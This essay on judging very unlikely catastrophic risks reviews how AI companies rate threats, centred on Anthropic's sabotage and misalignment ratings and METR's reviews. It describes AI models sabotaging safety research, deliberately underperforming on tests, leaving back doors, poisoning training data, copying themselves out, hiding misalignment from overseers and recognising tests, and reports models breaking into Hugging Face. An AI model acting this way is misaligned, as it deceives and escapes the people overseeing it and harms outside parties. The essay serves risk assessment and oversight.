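| **Reason** | A disaster this large by 2030 would require much more capable AI than exists today, and people would have to fail to stop it. We think rapid progress by 2030 is possible but less likely than not. |
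| **Evidence already counted** | The Hugging Face incident (July 2026) and METR's finding of faster progress at Anthropic (November 2026). |
| **Indicator A** | By 1 December 2027, METR or a government institute finds that an AI system can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown outside a test. Chance 10%. Estimate becomes 2.2% if this happens and 0.2% if not. |
| **Indicator B** | By the same date, an AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. Chance 4%. Estimate becomes 1.6% if this happens and 0.35% if not. |
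| **Indicator C** | By the same date, independent evaluators find that AI progress at two or more companies is at least three times as fast as before October 2025. Chance 20%. Estimate becomes 0.8% if this happens and 0.3% if not. |
| **Does not count** | Higher scores on mathematics tests, or public statements that contain no new evidence. |
| **If an indicator occurs** | A or B: meet within 14 days and begin preparing unless the meeting finds a written reason not to. C: ask the forecasters again within a month. Near misses: discuss at the next monthly check. |
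| **Who decides unclear cases** | An outside expert whom both the most and the least worried forecasters have accepted. |
| **Review date** | 1 December 2027, even if nothing has happened. Move the deadline to 2031 at the review, so that the estimate does not fall merely because less time is left. |
| **Person responsible** | Head of emerging risks, who checks the indicators on the first Monday of each month. The deputy takes over if the post is vacant. |

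## How AI companies assess threats they judge very unlikely

The companies that build the most capable AI models have the best evidence about those models, and they decide which dangers to test for. When such a company dismisses a threat, tests and precautions for it may never exist. Companies usually rate threats in words such as "very low" rather than in numbers, and they rate only the threats that someone has listed for assessment.

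### Which threats get onto the list

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) rates four threats. The first two are known chemical and biological weapons and novel ones. The third is research by AI systems that advances technology faster than society can cope with. The fourth is sabotage, in which an AI model uses its access inside an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions and so makes a later catastrophe more likely. It might, for example, alter the results of safety research.

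Anthropic gives two main reasons for including sabotage on its list of threats. The possible harm is nearly as large as that of the worst risks the company considers, and sabotage is at least plausible once AI models are about as capable as Anthropic's own research scientists. Judging how plausible a threat would be with a more capable model, as Anthropic does in the second reason, is a good rule for any list, because the threat can then be included years before any existing model could carry it out.

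Anthropic deliberately keeps its list of threats short. It describes them as "particularly salient" and does not aim to be comprehensive. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a claim-by-claim review of the next report published on thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz finds it odd that cyberattacks are still not among the main threats. He understands the likely reason, that a cyberattack alone would not be catastrophic enough, but thinks companies have to deal with the danger anyway.

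OpenAI has a more formal test. The second version of its Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, sets five conditions that a danger must meet before the company tracks it:

| Condition | What it requires | What it can exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Someone can describe how the AI capability would lead to severe harm | Dangers that nobody has worked out yet |
| Measurable | Tests can follow the capability closely | Dangers for which no good test exists |
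| Severe | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Smaller harms, however common |
| Net new | People could not do this, at this scale or cost, with the tools of 2021 | More of a harm that already exists |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | The harm is immediate, or nobody can repair it | Slow harms that people could still reverse |

Three categories of risk met OpenAI's criteria in 2025: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI put five others on a secondary list for further research. These included AI models deliberately doing badly on tests, copying themselves without permission and undermining safeguards, which cover much of what Anthropic calls sabotage.

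Reviewers should start by questioning the condition that a risk be "measurable." This condition makes sense for a company that wants to tie precautions to test results, but a danger can fail to meet it simply because nobody has funded a test.

The third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) starts from the main foreseeable routes to severe harm. For each route, staff work out the minimum capability a model would need to cause the harm, and the company must act when a model reaches that level. A route that nobody foresaw has no such level, so a model could become able to cause harm that way without anyone noticing.

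AI companies' tests for which risks to track can give opposite results for the same danger. OpenAI's first framework, in 2023, tracked AI's ability to persuade people. OpenAI dropped that category in April 2025 and left the problem to its other policies. Five months later, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework. A company that doesn't track manipulation hasn't necessarily judged it improbable.

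The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A company that signs the safety chapter must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It may conclude that its model adds little to any of them, but it must assess loss of control even if its staff think the idea is far-fetched.

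The signatory must also list other possible dangers to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, using past incidents and experience with similar models. It then decides which are serious and widespread enough to count, and for each of these it writes scenarios of how the harm could happen.

Neither OpenAI's framework nor Google DeepMind's requires the company to record the threats it considered and rejected, although OpenAI's secondary list partly serves as such a record. According to Mowshowitz's summary on thezvi, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic's policy asks for threat models, evidence, precautions and reviews of past decisions, but has no separate entry for rejected threats. The EU Code comes closest to requiring a record, because companies must describe to the EU's AI Office how they searched for risks. But it doesn't expressly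 require a reason for each rejection, and the public sees at most a summary.

### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic has rated the risk of sabotage several times since October 2025. In a trial report on its model Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) called the risk "very low, but not completely negligible". The company was moderately confident that the model had no consistent dangerous goals and could not reliably carry out complex sabotage undetected. It did not consider these judgments sufficient, so it also examined each route to harm separately.

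In February 2026 Anthropic rated the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible". It also said it would consider serious sabotage "highly plausible" if AI models routinely did important technical work with as little oversight as a senior employee gets. This condition is more useful to a reviewer than the rating, because an outsider can ask how much oversight the models get now.

In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) still called the risk very low for a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, but higher than for earlier models. In August, a second edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) raised the rating to "low". It covered the company's models up to 15 July, including an internal-only model it calls Model 2. Anthropic said that its arguments probably still supported "very low", but that recent cybersecurity incidents had made it less certain. OpenAI's models had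 broken into Hugging Face shortly before. Anthropic was allowing for the possibility that its argument was wrong, as Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg recommend for very small probabilities.

Nobody can tell how large the change was because, as Mowshowitz points out, Anthropic has no strict definition of "very low", "low" or "medium". A reader who takes "very low" to mean one in a million and "low" to mean one in 1,000 will see a thousandfold increase, while another might see a doubling.

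The August rating also covers less than the February one. In February, Anthropic included harm from models' "more innocent mistakes" in high-stakes situations. In August it renamed the threat "misalignment in high-stakes settings" and excluded honest mistakes and careless code. *Misalignment* here means, roughly, that a model's reasoning is unethical, illegal or contrary to the principles its developer set for it. The narrower definition should have lowered the rating if nothing else had changed, so Anthropic's concern probably increased more than the change in rating suggests.

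### The argument behind "low"

Anthropic's August argument is the most detailed that any company has published for a low rating. It starts from a definition of the risk as the total catastrophic harm to be expected from misaligned behaviour that nobody prevents. It then considers misalignment that Anthropic already knows about and misalignment that it doesn't. The unknown kind may be *pervasive*, which means that it shows up in a wide range of situations, or *context-dependent*, which means that it appears only in a few. For each kind,

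expected harm = probability that it exists × harm if it exists × share of the harm that nobody prevents

Eight claims fill in this formula. The third is that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". Anthropic supports it in four ways, and its own verdict on each is weaker than the conclusion:

| Evidence | How unlikely it makes the misalignment |
|---|---|
| Experience with Anthropic's earlier models | Unlikely |
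| Experience with training processes designed to produce misaligned models | Somewhat unlikely |
| The way Anthropic trained the current models | Somewhat unlikely |
| Tests of the current models' alignment | Unlikely |
| All four together | Very unlikely |

Four modest pieces of evidence can justify a strong conclusion if they are independent. Suppose a reviewer initially sees a 20% chance that the model is misaligned in this way, and each piece is four times as likely to look reassuring if the model is sound as if it is misaligned. If all four look reassuring, their combined likelihood ratio is 4⁴, or 256, and the probability of misalignment falls to about 0.1%.

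But a model that could hide its misalignment would look reassuring in all four. If a misaligned model has a 5% chance of being able to do that, the chance that it passes everything is

0.05 + 0.95 ÷ 256 ≈ 5.4%

The likelihood ratio is then only about 19, and the probability falls to 1.3%. Many people would call both 0.1% and 1.3% "very unlikely", although the second is 13 times as high.

This is why Anthropic's first claim, that its models probably can't deceive their overseers, matters more than the others. The company acknowledges that several other claims would fail if this one did. The evidence for it is that the models reason poorly without writing their reasoning down and are bad at concealing what they do. Mowshowitz thinks the claim is probably true for now, but notes that most of the evidence comes from tests, and a model with strong hidden abilities might recognise a test. Anthropic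 lists this as a limitation of its argument, along with the chance that models' abilities or inclinations will change suddenly as the models grow.

The eighth claim covers misalignment that somebody causes on purpose, a risk Anthropic rates "low". The overall risk includes this one, so the overall rating could not have been "very low" whatever the other claims showed.

### "Threat modeling is sufficient"

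This analysis covers only eight routes to catastrophe. An AI model could make a half-hearted effort at safety research or sabotage it. It could leave back doors in code for later models to use, or poison the data that will train them. It could copy itself to outside computers, or keep running inside the company without permission. It could also sabotage work at other AI developers, or interfere with the decisions of major governments.

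Anthropic's seventh claim, "Threat modeling is sufficient", is that its list of eight routes is good enough. The claim is a catch-all for any routes the list omits. A reviewer who accepts the arguments about the eight routes can stop there only if this claim is true. Otherwise, the low rating applies to only part of the risk.

Mowshowitz rejects the claim because people who list eight dangers and then work out an answer to each have shown only that they can deal with dangers they have thought of. Their success would be better evidence if they had prepared their defences without seeing the list, because it would then indicate how well they could handle dangers that nobody expected. Mowshowitz adds that the routes involve rather theatrical villainy, whereas most of the harm in the OpenAI incident was a side effect of models pursuing something else.

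The August report lists essentially the same eight routes as the February one. This might mean the list was complete, or that nobody had looked hard for a ninth route. Anthropic could find out by asking people who have not seen the list to write their own, and by checking how many real incidents at any AI company fall outside it. If a quarter of those incidents do, the seventh claim needs a numerical estimate.

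### A route the February report had not considered

Anthropic soon had evidence of its own omissions, although they concerned biological weapons rather than sabotage. In April 2026 it discovered that filters meant to block help with such weapons had been off for eleven months on the platforms where contractors test and rate its models' answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* puts the number of exchanges at 133 million. *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that about 50,000 vetted contractors used the platforms, which the February report had not treated as a possible route to harm.

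Anthropic went back through the conversations and picked out 1,197 suspicious ones, of which 757 came from its own teams. It found no clear case of malicious use. It nevertheless decided that the February rating of "very low" for these weapons should have been "low". (Some news reports confused this correction with the new rating for misalignment.)

Anthropic had considered how the public might misuse its models and which precautions would stop them, but it had left out the contractors. Better estimates in February would not have prevented this mistake, because no probability in the argument was wrong in a way that a reviewer could have spotted. To find the omission, a reviewer would have had to ask for a list of everybody who could use the models and compare it with the list of people the argument covered.

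Anthropic concluded that other problems it didn't know about had become more likely. That is sensible, because a gap this large that stayed open for most of a year is evidence about how carefully the company compiled the list.

### What METR's reviewers found

Anthropic has asked METR to review several of its risk ratings. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) accepted the first. In March 2026, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of sabotage from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. However, the reviewers disputed several of the supporting claims and suspected that the model had undesirable behaviours that nobody had detected.

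Anthropic's argument about automated research did less well. The February report rated that risk "very low", mainly because of a survey of 16 staff. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that this did not adequately support the rating. The survey covered whether the model could replace researchers, and the argument overlooked the possibility that it could greatly speed up research without replacing them. The second version of METR's review took account of Anthropic's planned changes to its report.

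These reviews show that reviewers need to judge a rating separately from the argument for it. In March the reviewers accepted the rating but not all the reasons for it. In May they found the reasons inadequate, but that did not mean the risk was high. A company that quotes only the reviewers' agreement with a rating leaves out their assessment of the reasons, which would help someone decide how long to rely on the rating.

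The reviewers' access varied as well. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, call their October review "relatively lightweight", because they worked only from the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, though it did neither. Reviewers who see only a company's report can test its logic but can't discover anything the company left out by accident, as Anthropic did with the contractors.

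METR saw much more material for its next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026). METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### What would change a rating

Anthropic's indicator is a threshold that the company crosses when AI has doubled the pace of AI progress compared with the time before AI helped with the research. Anthropic fears something far more extreme, in which AI research accelerates itself and achieves in a year what would otherwise take a thousand to ten billion times the resources. A doubling is supposed to give warning of that well in advance, so the risk could have been low even if the warning should perhaps have been triggered.

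In August Anthropic believed that the pace had increased but not quite doubled. METR estimated in November that it had roughly doubled. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* on thezvi, interpreted the evidence as showing that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. On 10 November Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

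The date matters because Anthropic's policy lists safety work the company plans to finish by the time it reaches the threshold, including much stronger security and complete records of its AI development. In August, Mowshowitz judged that Anthropic was not close to finishing all of this work. If the models reached the threshold in July, the work was already late while the company still believed it had time.

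A threshold that depends on a disputed measurement needs a safety margin. Anthropic's own staff could not say exactly how much AI was speeding up their work, and METR's researchers disagreed among themselves. If the estimated speedup could be anywhere between 1.5 and 2.5, it is sensible to begin the safety work at 1.5.

Anthropic also uses a test with clearer results, which measures how often a model can find the cause of problems that the company's researchers have already solved. Anthropic thinks a score of about 85% would indicate that a model could replace its research staff. Model 2 scored 62.8%, up from 54.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. Outsiders can track the score across reports and see how far it is from 85%.

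Companies can also change their risk thresholds. In the August report, Anthropic rewrote its thresholds for automated research and for novel biological weapons. The weapons threshold used to cover models that would significantly help an attacker, and it now covers models that can stand in for scarce human experts. Mowshowitz considers the expert scenario a reasonable main concern but worries about considering only that scenario. Mowshowitz also expects that any leading company will redefine a threshold if its model technically crosses it without seeming dangerous.

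Some changes to a company's risk thresholds are improvements, since a company that could never relax a rule would write only weak ones. But a company might also rewrite a threshold when a model is about to cross it. It could reduce suspicion of this by applying both the old and the new wording in one report and stating whether the results differ.

### How nuclear engineers screen out hazards

Engineers who assess nuclear power plants also have to ignore most of the disasters they can imagine. In the United States they follow a standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers and the American Nuclear Society. It starts with a long list of external hazards, such as floods, aircraft crashes, landslides and meteorites. Engineers may drop a hazard if it cannot physically affect the site, or if a deliberately pessimistic calculation shows that it would damage the reactor core less than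 once in a million years.

The analyst then has to record which hazards they dropped and why. If someone builds an airport nearby ten years later, a new analyst can check how many flights the old entry for aircraft crashes assumed and redo the calculation. If an AI company has written only "very low", later analysts have no assumptions to check or calculation to update.

With a numerical limit, assessors can also check whether many small omissions add up to a large risk. The US regulator's target for damage to a reactor core from all causes is about once in 10,000 years. One hazard at the screening limit uses up only 1% of that, but a hundred such hazards would use up all of it. Assessors can't do this check on a list of AI threats that are each rated "very low", because the ratings aren't numbers they can add.

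The method has limits even in its own field. Engineers can count aircraft crashes and measure how often pumps fail, but for rare natural disasters they need a theory of what nature can do. If that theory understates the danger, even a pessimistic calculation can be too optimistic.

### The tsunami estimate at Fukushima

The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) had several estimates of the largest tsunami that could reach its Fukushima Daiichi plant, where the ground around the first four reactors was about 10 metres above the sea:

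| Year | Height | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1966 | 3.1 m | The highest water recorded at a nearby port, after the 1960 earthquake in Chile |
| 2002 | 5.7 m | A civil engineering society's method, based on known past earthquakes |
| 2008 | Up to 15.7 m | TEPCO's trial calculation, based on a government assessment of future earthquakes |
| 2009 | 6.1 m | The civil engineers' method again, with newer data |
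| 11 March 2011 | About 13 to 15 m | The tsunami that flooded the plant |

In the 2002 government assessment, a committee of earthquake scientists concluded that a large tsunami-producing earthquake could occur anywhere along the trench off Japan's Pacific coast, including stretches with no record of one. It put the chance at about 20% in 30 years for the whole trench and 6% for any particular stretch. The committee had fairly low confidence in its assessment.

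TEPCO's engineers applied the assessment to their plant in 2008 and calculated a tsunami height of 15.7 metres. Managers doubted the assessment, so they asked the civil engineering society to study the question and left the plant's defences unchanged in the meantime. TEPCO reported the figure to the regulator on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami.

Asking for a second opinion was reasonable, since other experts also had doubts. But for three years the managers in effect treated a disputed estimate as zero. A 6% chance over 30 years is about one in 500 a year. If a manager had thought there was only a 10% chance that the committee was right, and no risk if it was wrong, the annual risk would still have been about one in 5,000. European regulators now expect nuclear plants to withstand natural events that happen as rarely as once in 10,000 years, so by that standard even this manager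 would have had to act.

A sea wall would have cost tens of billions of yen and taken about four years, so it would probably not have been finished in time. Cheaper precautions, such as watertight doors for the emergency generators, might have been. At the Tokai plant, further down the coast, the operator had raised a wall around its seawater pumps from 4.9 to 6.1 metres in response to a new local tsunami estimate. The tsunami there reached about 5.4 metres. The work was not quite complete and one pump flooded, but the others kept cooling the reactor.

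The 2008 calculation looks more decisive in hindsight than it was. Japan's parliamentary investigation called the accident man-made, and found that TEPCO and the regulator had known since 2006 that a tsunami above ground level could cut off all power to the plant. But in 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the acquittal of two former executives, after lower courts had found that the earthquake assessment was not reliable enough to oblige them to shut the plant down. Criminal courts decide whether a particular person should have foreseen a disaster. A safety assessor needs much less evidence to act, because a one-in-ten chance that an alarming estimate is right may be enough to justify a watertight door.

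An AI company faces the same choice when one team's analysis is far more worrying than the official one. It would be a mistake to commission another study without setting a deadline or taking precautions in the meantime.

### What quantitative models add

Some researchers want AI companies to calculate risks the way nuclear engineers do. In December 2025 the nonprofit SaferAI and its collaborators published models of nine kinds of AI-assisted cyberattack. They divided each attack into steps and estimated how AI would change the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much damage they do. They then combined the estimates in a simulation.

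A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this works:

| | Without AI | With AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups able to attack | 100 | 150 | × 1.5 |
| Attempts per group per year | 4 | 6 | × 1.5 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 5% | 8% | × 1.6 |
| Damage per success | $2 million | $2.5 million | × 1.25 |
| Expected damage per year | $40 million | $180 million | × 4.5 |

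The damage more than quadruples even though no single change looks dramatic, so someone who considered the steps one at a time might have rated the effect of AI as small in every row. A company can also use the table to decide what to investigate next. If the chance of success turned out to be 5% with AI too, the total would fall to about $113 million, so an experiment on that step could resolve much of the disagreement.

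The first column can come from police reports and insurance claims. The second comes largely from expert judgment, because there is little historical data yet. SaferAI asked human specialists, as well as AI models instructed to answer as specialists would. It used tests of AI models as a guide, but someone still had to judge what a given test score implies about the success of a real attack.

Errors in those judgments multiply. If each of the four could easily be wrong by a factor of two, and the errors are unrelated, the combined estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of about four. If the specialists share a mistaken view of what AI can do, their estimates will all be too high or all too low, and the combined estimate could be wrong by a factor of 16. A simulation that treats the judgments as independent will then give much too narrow a range.

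Sabotage by an AI model is harder still to assess. Anthropic's formula requires estimates of the probability that severe hidden misalignment exists, the harm it would cause and the share of that harm that nobody would prevent, but there are no past cases on which to base them. Suppose one assessor estimates a 1% probability of misalignment, a 5% chance that it would cause a catastrophe and a 50% share unprevented. The result is 0.025%, or one in 4,000. Another assessor who triples the first two estimates gets about one in 440, and nobody could prove either of them wrong.

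Writing the numbers down is still useful, as long as nobody treats the result as a measurement. Two assessors who both call a risk "low" may think they agree until they fill in the formula and see that their estimates differ ninefold, entirely because of two inputs they could discuss.

### The conflict of interest

TEPCO's managers were judging a risk that their own company would have had to spend a great deal of money to fix. AI companies are in a similar position. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that most public information about the technology's risks comes from the companies, and that Anthropic was preparing what might become the largest share listing in history. A rating of "high" could delay a product and frighten investors. This can affect the result without anyone lying, if staff simply look harder for mistakes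 in an alarming analysis than in a reassuring one.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team of outside reviewers from METR would get access similar to an employee's. The company argues that it can't publish everything, since some information would help criminals or competitors, but that evaluators can see the evidence and publish their conclusions. It says evaluators should own no shares in the company and should not depend on it financially.

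METR accepts no payment from AI companies, although they give it free use of their models. It also depends on them for access, which a company can withdraw. The arrangement would be stronger if a law or regulator guaranteed that access.

Anthropic also decides what the evaluators may publish. It said it removed so much from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) because the evidence could help other developers move faster. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish wrote that explaining what drives the speed-up would give competitors a "roadmap" and make the risks worse. That may well be true, but outsiders now have to take METR's word for its conclusion, as they previously had to take Anthropic's. This is an improvement only because METR has less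 to gain from a low rating.

Two other checks have been weaker. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, part of Anthropic's governance, can request an external review of the risk reports. It had not requested one for the August report, and Mowshowitz thinks it should next time. Anthropic also had its own model Mythos 5 review the report, with access to internal documents. According to *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия*, the review described the report as mostly candid, but criticized one section as more reassuring than the full record allowed and objected that the most informative incident was missing. Anthropic called the criticism fair and published it. The criticism was useful, but any reassurance in the review deserves little weight, because the report is partly about whether models like Mythos 5 can be trusted.

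Nathan Calvin, who works on AI safety policy, criticized Anthropic for decisions that seemed to put growth first, including a new safety policy that dropped its old commitment to stop if the company could not show that its models were safe. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, admitted some mistakes in a reply that Mowshowitz reprints in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* on thezvi, but defended the policy change as necessary flexibility. He also listed choices that cost the company money. Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not release them generally until June, and its filters against biological weapons are strict enough to annoy the biologists who use its products.

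Those sacrifices are good evidence that Anthropic takes seriously the threats it has listed. They are much weaker evidence of how it treats a threat it has rated "very low" or never considered, because a company makes no sacrifice for a danger it doesn't believe in. To judge how it treats those threats, an outsider has to look at how it responds to bad news about its own assessments. Anthropic published the contractor episode and lowered its opinion of its February rating when it could probably have kept quiet. Mowshowitz expected mistakes at least as bad as those in the August report, and was surprised that the company disclosed them. A company that publishes no such corrections may have made fewer mistakes, or may not have looked for them.

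## When to leave a hypothesis dismissed

A risk office that reopened every dismissed hypothesis would have no time left for the dangers it already takes seriously. Some hypotheses should stay dismissed, even if forecasters don't consider them impossible. People often treat three separate decisions as one: what probability to assign a hypothesis, whether to investigate it, and whether to act on it.

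The probability assigned to a hypothesis should depend only on the evidence. Investigating it makes sense if the findings could change what somebody does, and if that change would be worth the time and money spent. Whether to act depends on the probability, the possible loss, and what the available precautions require and achieve.

The hypothesis that hostile aliens will reach Earth this century involves no contradiction, so under Cromwell's rule it deserves a probability above zero. But a month of research would hardly change that probability, and governments have no precaution worth paying for. Forecasters can therefore keep the probability above zero without researching the hypothesis further.

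An office can also take precautions against a danger without investigating it. Offline copies of hospital records protect against AI-assisted attacks, ordinary criminals and fires, so a hospital should keep them even if it considers an AI-assisted attack implausible. And an office can stop investigating a danger it considers likely if it has already chosen its precautions and no finding would change them.

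A low probability doesn't settle whether to act. *The Economics of p(doom)* models a planner who weighs economic growth against extinction. If extinction could come only at the moment AI takes over, the planner would accept the takeover only if the chance of extinction was below 0.28%. Forecasters might call both 0.1% and 0.4% negligible, but the planner would accept the takeover at 0.1% and refuse it at 0.4%. The planner would also spend at least 10% of consumption every year to remove the risk, even on Yann LeCun's low estimates. However, the model represents LeCun's view with a 1% chance of each of its two failures, much higher than "effectively zero".

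### The cost of looking again

Time spent on one danger can't be spent on another. Harford warns that the most dangerous risks are those people stop watching because they are worrying about something else, and mentions nuclear war, pandemics and climate change.

In a Breakthrough Journal essay, two authors similarly complain that the debate about AI safety has concentrated on far-fetched routes to extinction and neglected the more obvious ways people could misuse AI. They point out that the high-profile incidents involved models in tests designed to push them to their limits, much as test pilots push a prototype aircraft. Before the Hugging Face incident, for example, OpenAI had deliberately turned off safeguards used in its commercial products.

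That is a good reason not to assume released models would behave the same way, but a weaker reason to ignore the incident, because the test harmed a company that had no part in it.

The essay does not recommend ignoring catastrophes. It criticises a RAND study for ruling out nuclear extinction on the grounds that there are too few warheads to kill everyone, even though hundreds of millions or billions could still die.

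People who look for threats may also see too many. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, analysed more than 60,000 judgments by national security officials from over forty NATO allies and partners. The officials were overwhelmingly overconfident and especially prone to false positives, despite strong incentives to be accurate. A team that searches for AI dangers could easily have the same bias. Listing many routes to a catastrophe can inflate the team's estimates further.

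### Pascal's mugging

The best-known argument against taking tiny probabilities seriously is the story in Bostrom (2009), *Pascal's mugging*. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks the mathematician Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him many times over. Pascal refuses, partly because he doubts the mugger has that much money. The mugger then claims to have magical powers. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger has these powers and will keep his word at one in 10 quadrillion.

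The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, so the mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days. The expected gain is

1,000 quadrillion ÷ 10 quadrillion = 100 happy days

Pascal would be giving up one day for an expected hundred. He finds no flaw in the mathematics, so he hands over his wallet. Assigning a lower probability to the mugger's promise would not have saved him, because the mugger could have promised more.

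*Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (Kent, 2026) shows how much an expected loss can grow when it includes future generations. If the chance that a collider destroys the Earth is at most 2 in 100,000, the expected loss is at most about 100,000 living people. Including future generations raises it to 10 trillion by Kent's very rough estimate, 100 million times as many, without any new evidence about the collider. Anyone could use the same method to demand a review of an AI scenario.

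Kent thinks future lives should count, but wants a lower bound on the probability, an upper bound on the impact, and a search for other hypotheses that score as high or higher before a calculation that includes those lives sways anyone. The mugger's offer fails on all three because Pascal made up his probability, the mugger can raise the reward at will, and another stranger might have magical powers and reward people who keep their wallets.

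Catastrophic AI risk does better on these tests, though not perfectly. Forecasters' estimates are not lower bounds, and some people would put the probability far lower. But if a reviewer counts only people alive today, the loss has a clear upper bound, and the reviewer can compare the expected loss with that from pandemics and nuclear war. At a probability of 0.1%, the expected loss from extinction is 8 million lives.

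Even for forecasters who care about future people, it is useful to check whether a hypothesis deserves work when only living people are counted. If it deserves work only after someone adds trillions of future lives, the case for it depends almost entirely on the stakes. Such a case can be built from plausible claims, without any magic. In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021), a stranger in a pub asks Pascal's descendant for a pint, citing humanity's long future and the tiny chance that an everyday action will affect it.

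### Rounding small probabilities down to zero

One way to resist Pascal's mugging is to treat every probability below some limit as zero, however much is at stake. The philosopher Bradley Monton defends this policy in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* traces the idea, now known as *Nicolausian discounting*, to Nicolaus Bernoulli, who proposed it in 1714.

Monton argues from the fact that people live only once. Someone who keeps paying for tiny chances of enormous rewards will very probably end up poor, and the fortune won by some rare other person will not compensate them.

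Smith states the rule precisely in *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*. You choose a threshold, remove every outcome whose probability is below it, scale up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 100%, and calculate the expected value as usual. This doesn't break Cromwell's rule, because you still believe the removed outcomes have a positive probability and treat it as zero only for the decision.

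Smith then shows that the answer can depend on how you describe the risk. Suppose you want to drill into a wall to hang a painting. One in 10,000 similar houses has asbestos in the walls, half of them blue asbestos and half brown. Your threshold for ignoring an outcome is one in 15,000. If you list "asbestos" as one outcome, you have to consider it. If you list the two colours separately, each has a probability of one in 20,000, so you may ignore both and drill.

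The same thing can happen to an AI catastrophe. Suppose its probability is 0.1%, divided equally among routes that cannot happen together, and a government ignores anything below 0.01%:

| Number of routes listed | Probability of each | Total the government considers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 0.02% | 0.1% |
| 20 | 0.005% | 0 |

The more thoroughly the government's analysts describe the danger, the more likely it is to disappear from the calculation.

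Always using the most detailed description to avoid this would put every outcome below the threshold, including the harmless ones. Smith notes that drilling could release plaster, wood and concrete in millions of slightly different mixtures. Each would be too improbable to count, so there would be nothing left to calculate.

A better method is to add up the probabilities of all outcomes at least as bad as the one in question and compare the total with the threshold. The government in the table would then consider the full 0.1%, no matter how many routes it listed. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* describes a method of this kind called *tail discounting*.

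This still fails when a risk is spread across many decisions. Rethink Priorities gives the example of an asteroid that will destroy all life unless someone deflects it. A billion people could each fire a missile at moderate cost, with a one-in-a-billion chance of success. If everyone fires, there is a 63% chance that at least one missile works. But if everyone ignores probabilities below one in 100 million, nobody fires. Similarly, drivers who ignored the risk of each journey would never wear a seat belt, even though the risks add up over a lifetime. AI companies could make the same mistake by applying a probability threshold to each new model separately.

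The rule also has an uncomfortable consequence when one person imposes a risk on another. Smith imagines a lottery in which an innocent person dies if an official draws the one marked ticket. Under the rule, the official could ignore the chance of killing someone if there were enough blank tickets, which seems wrong however many blanks there are.

Beckstead and Thomas argue in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that we have to choose among three options, all of which have problems. We can be *reckless* and give up something good and certain for a tiny chance of something vast. We can be *timid* and sometimes refuse an enormously larger gain because it is very slightly less probable. Or we can deny that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

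Rethink Priorities offers a more limited defence of rounding down, which suits forecasters better. On this view, we may be allowed to ignore a probability when our evidence is too coarse to measure it. We know the exact chance of winning a fair lottery, so we can use it however small it is. But we have only a vague belief about the chance that a mugger has magical powers, and no evidence that could distinguish one in a trillion from one in a quadrillion.

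A probability can be vague without being small. If reasonable estimates run from one in a billion to 2%, ignoring the hypothesis means choosing the lowest estimates. An office can reasonably leave a hypothesis uninvestigated if every defensible estimate of the combined risk falls below a set threshold. AI-caused extinction by 2100 would fail that test at any threshold near one in a million, because some informed people's estimates are far higher.

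### Are the probabilities good enough to use?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think governments should not rely on anyone's probability of AI-caused extinction. In their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, which they republished in October 2026, they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that none works for this risk.

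A forecaster can estimate a risk from a group of similar past cases, called a *reference class*. Insurers, for example, estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of other drivers in the same city. People have proposed animal extinctions and the industrial revolution as reference classes for AI, but Narayanan and Kapoor think neither is evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

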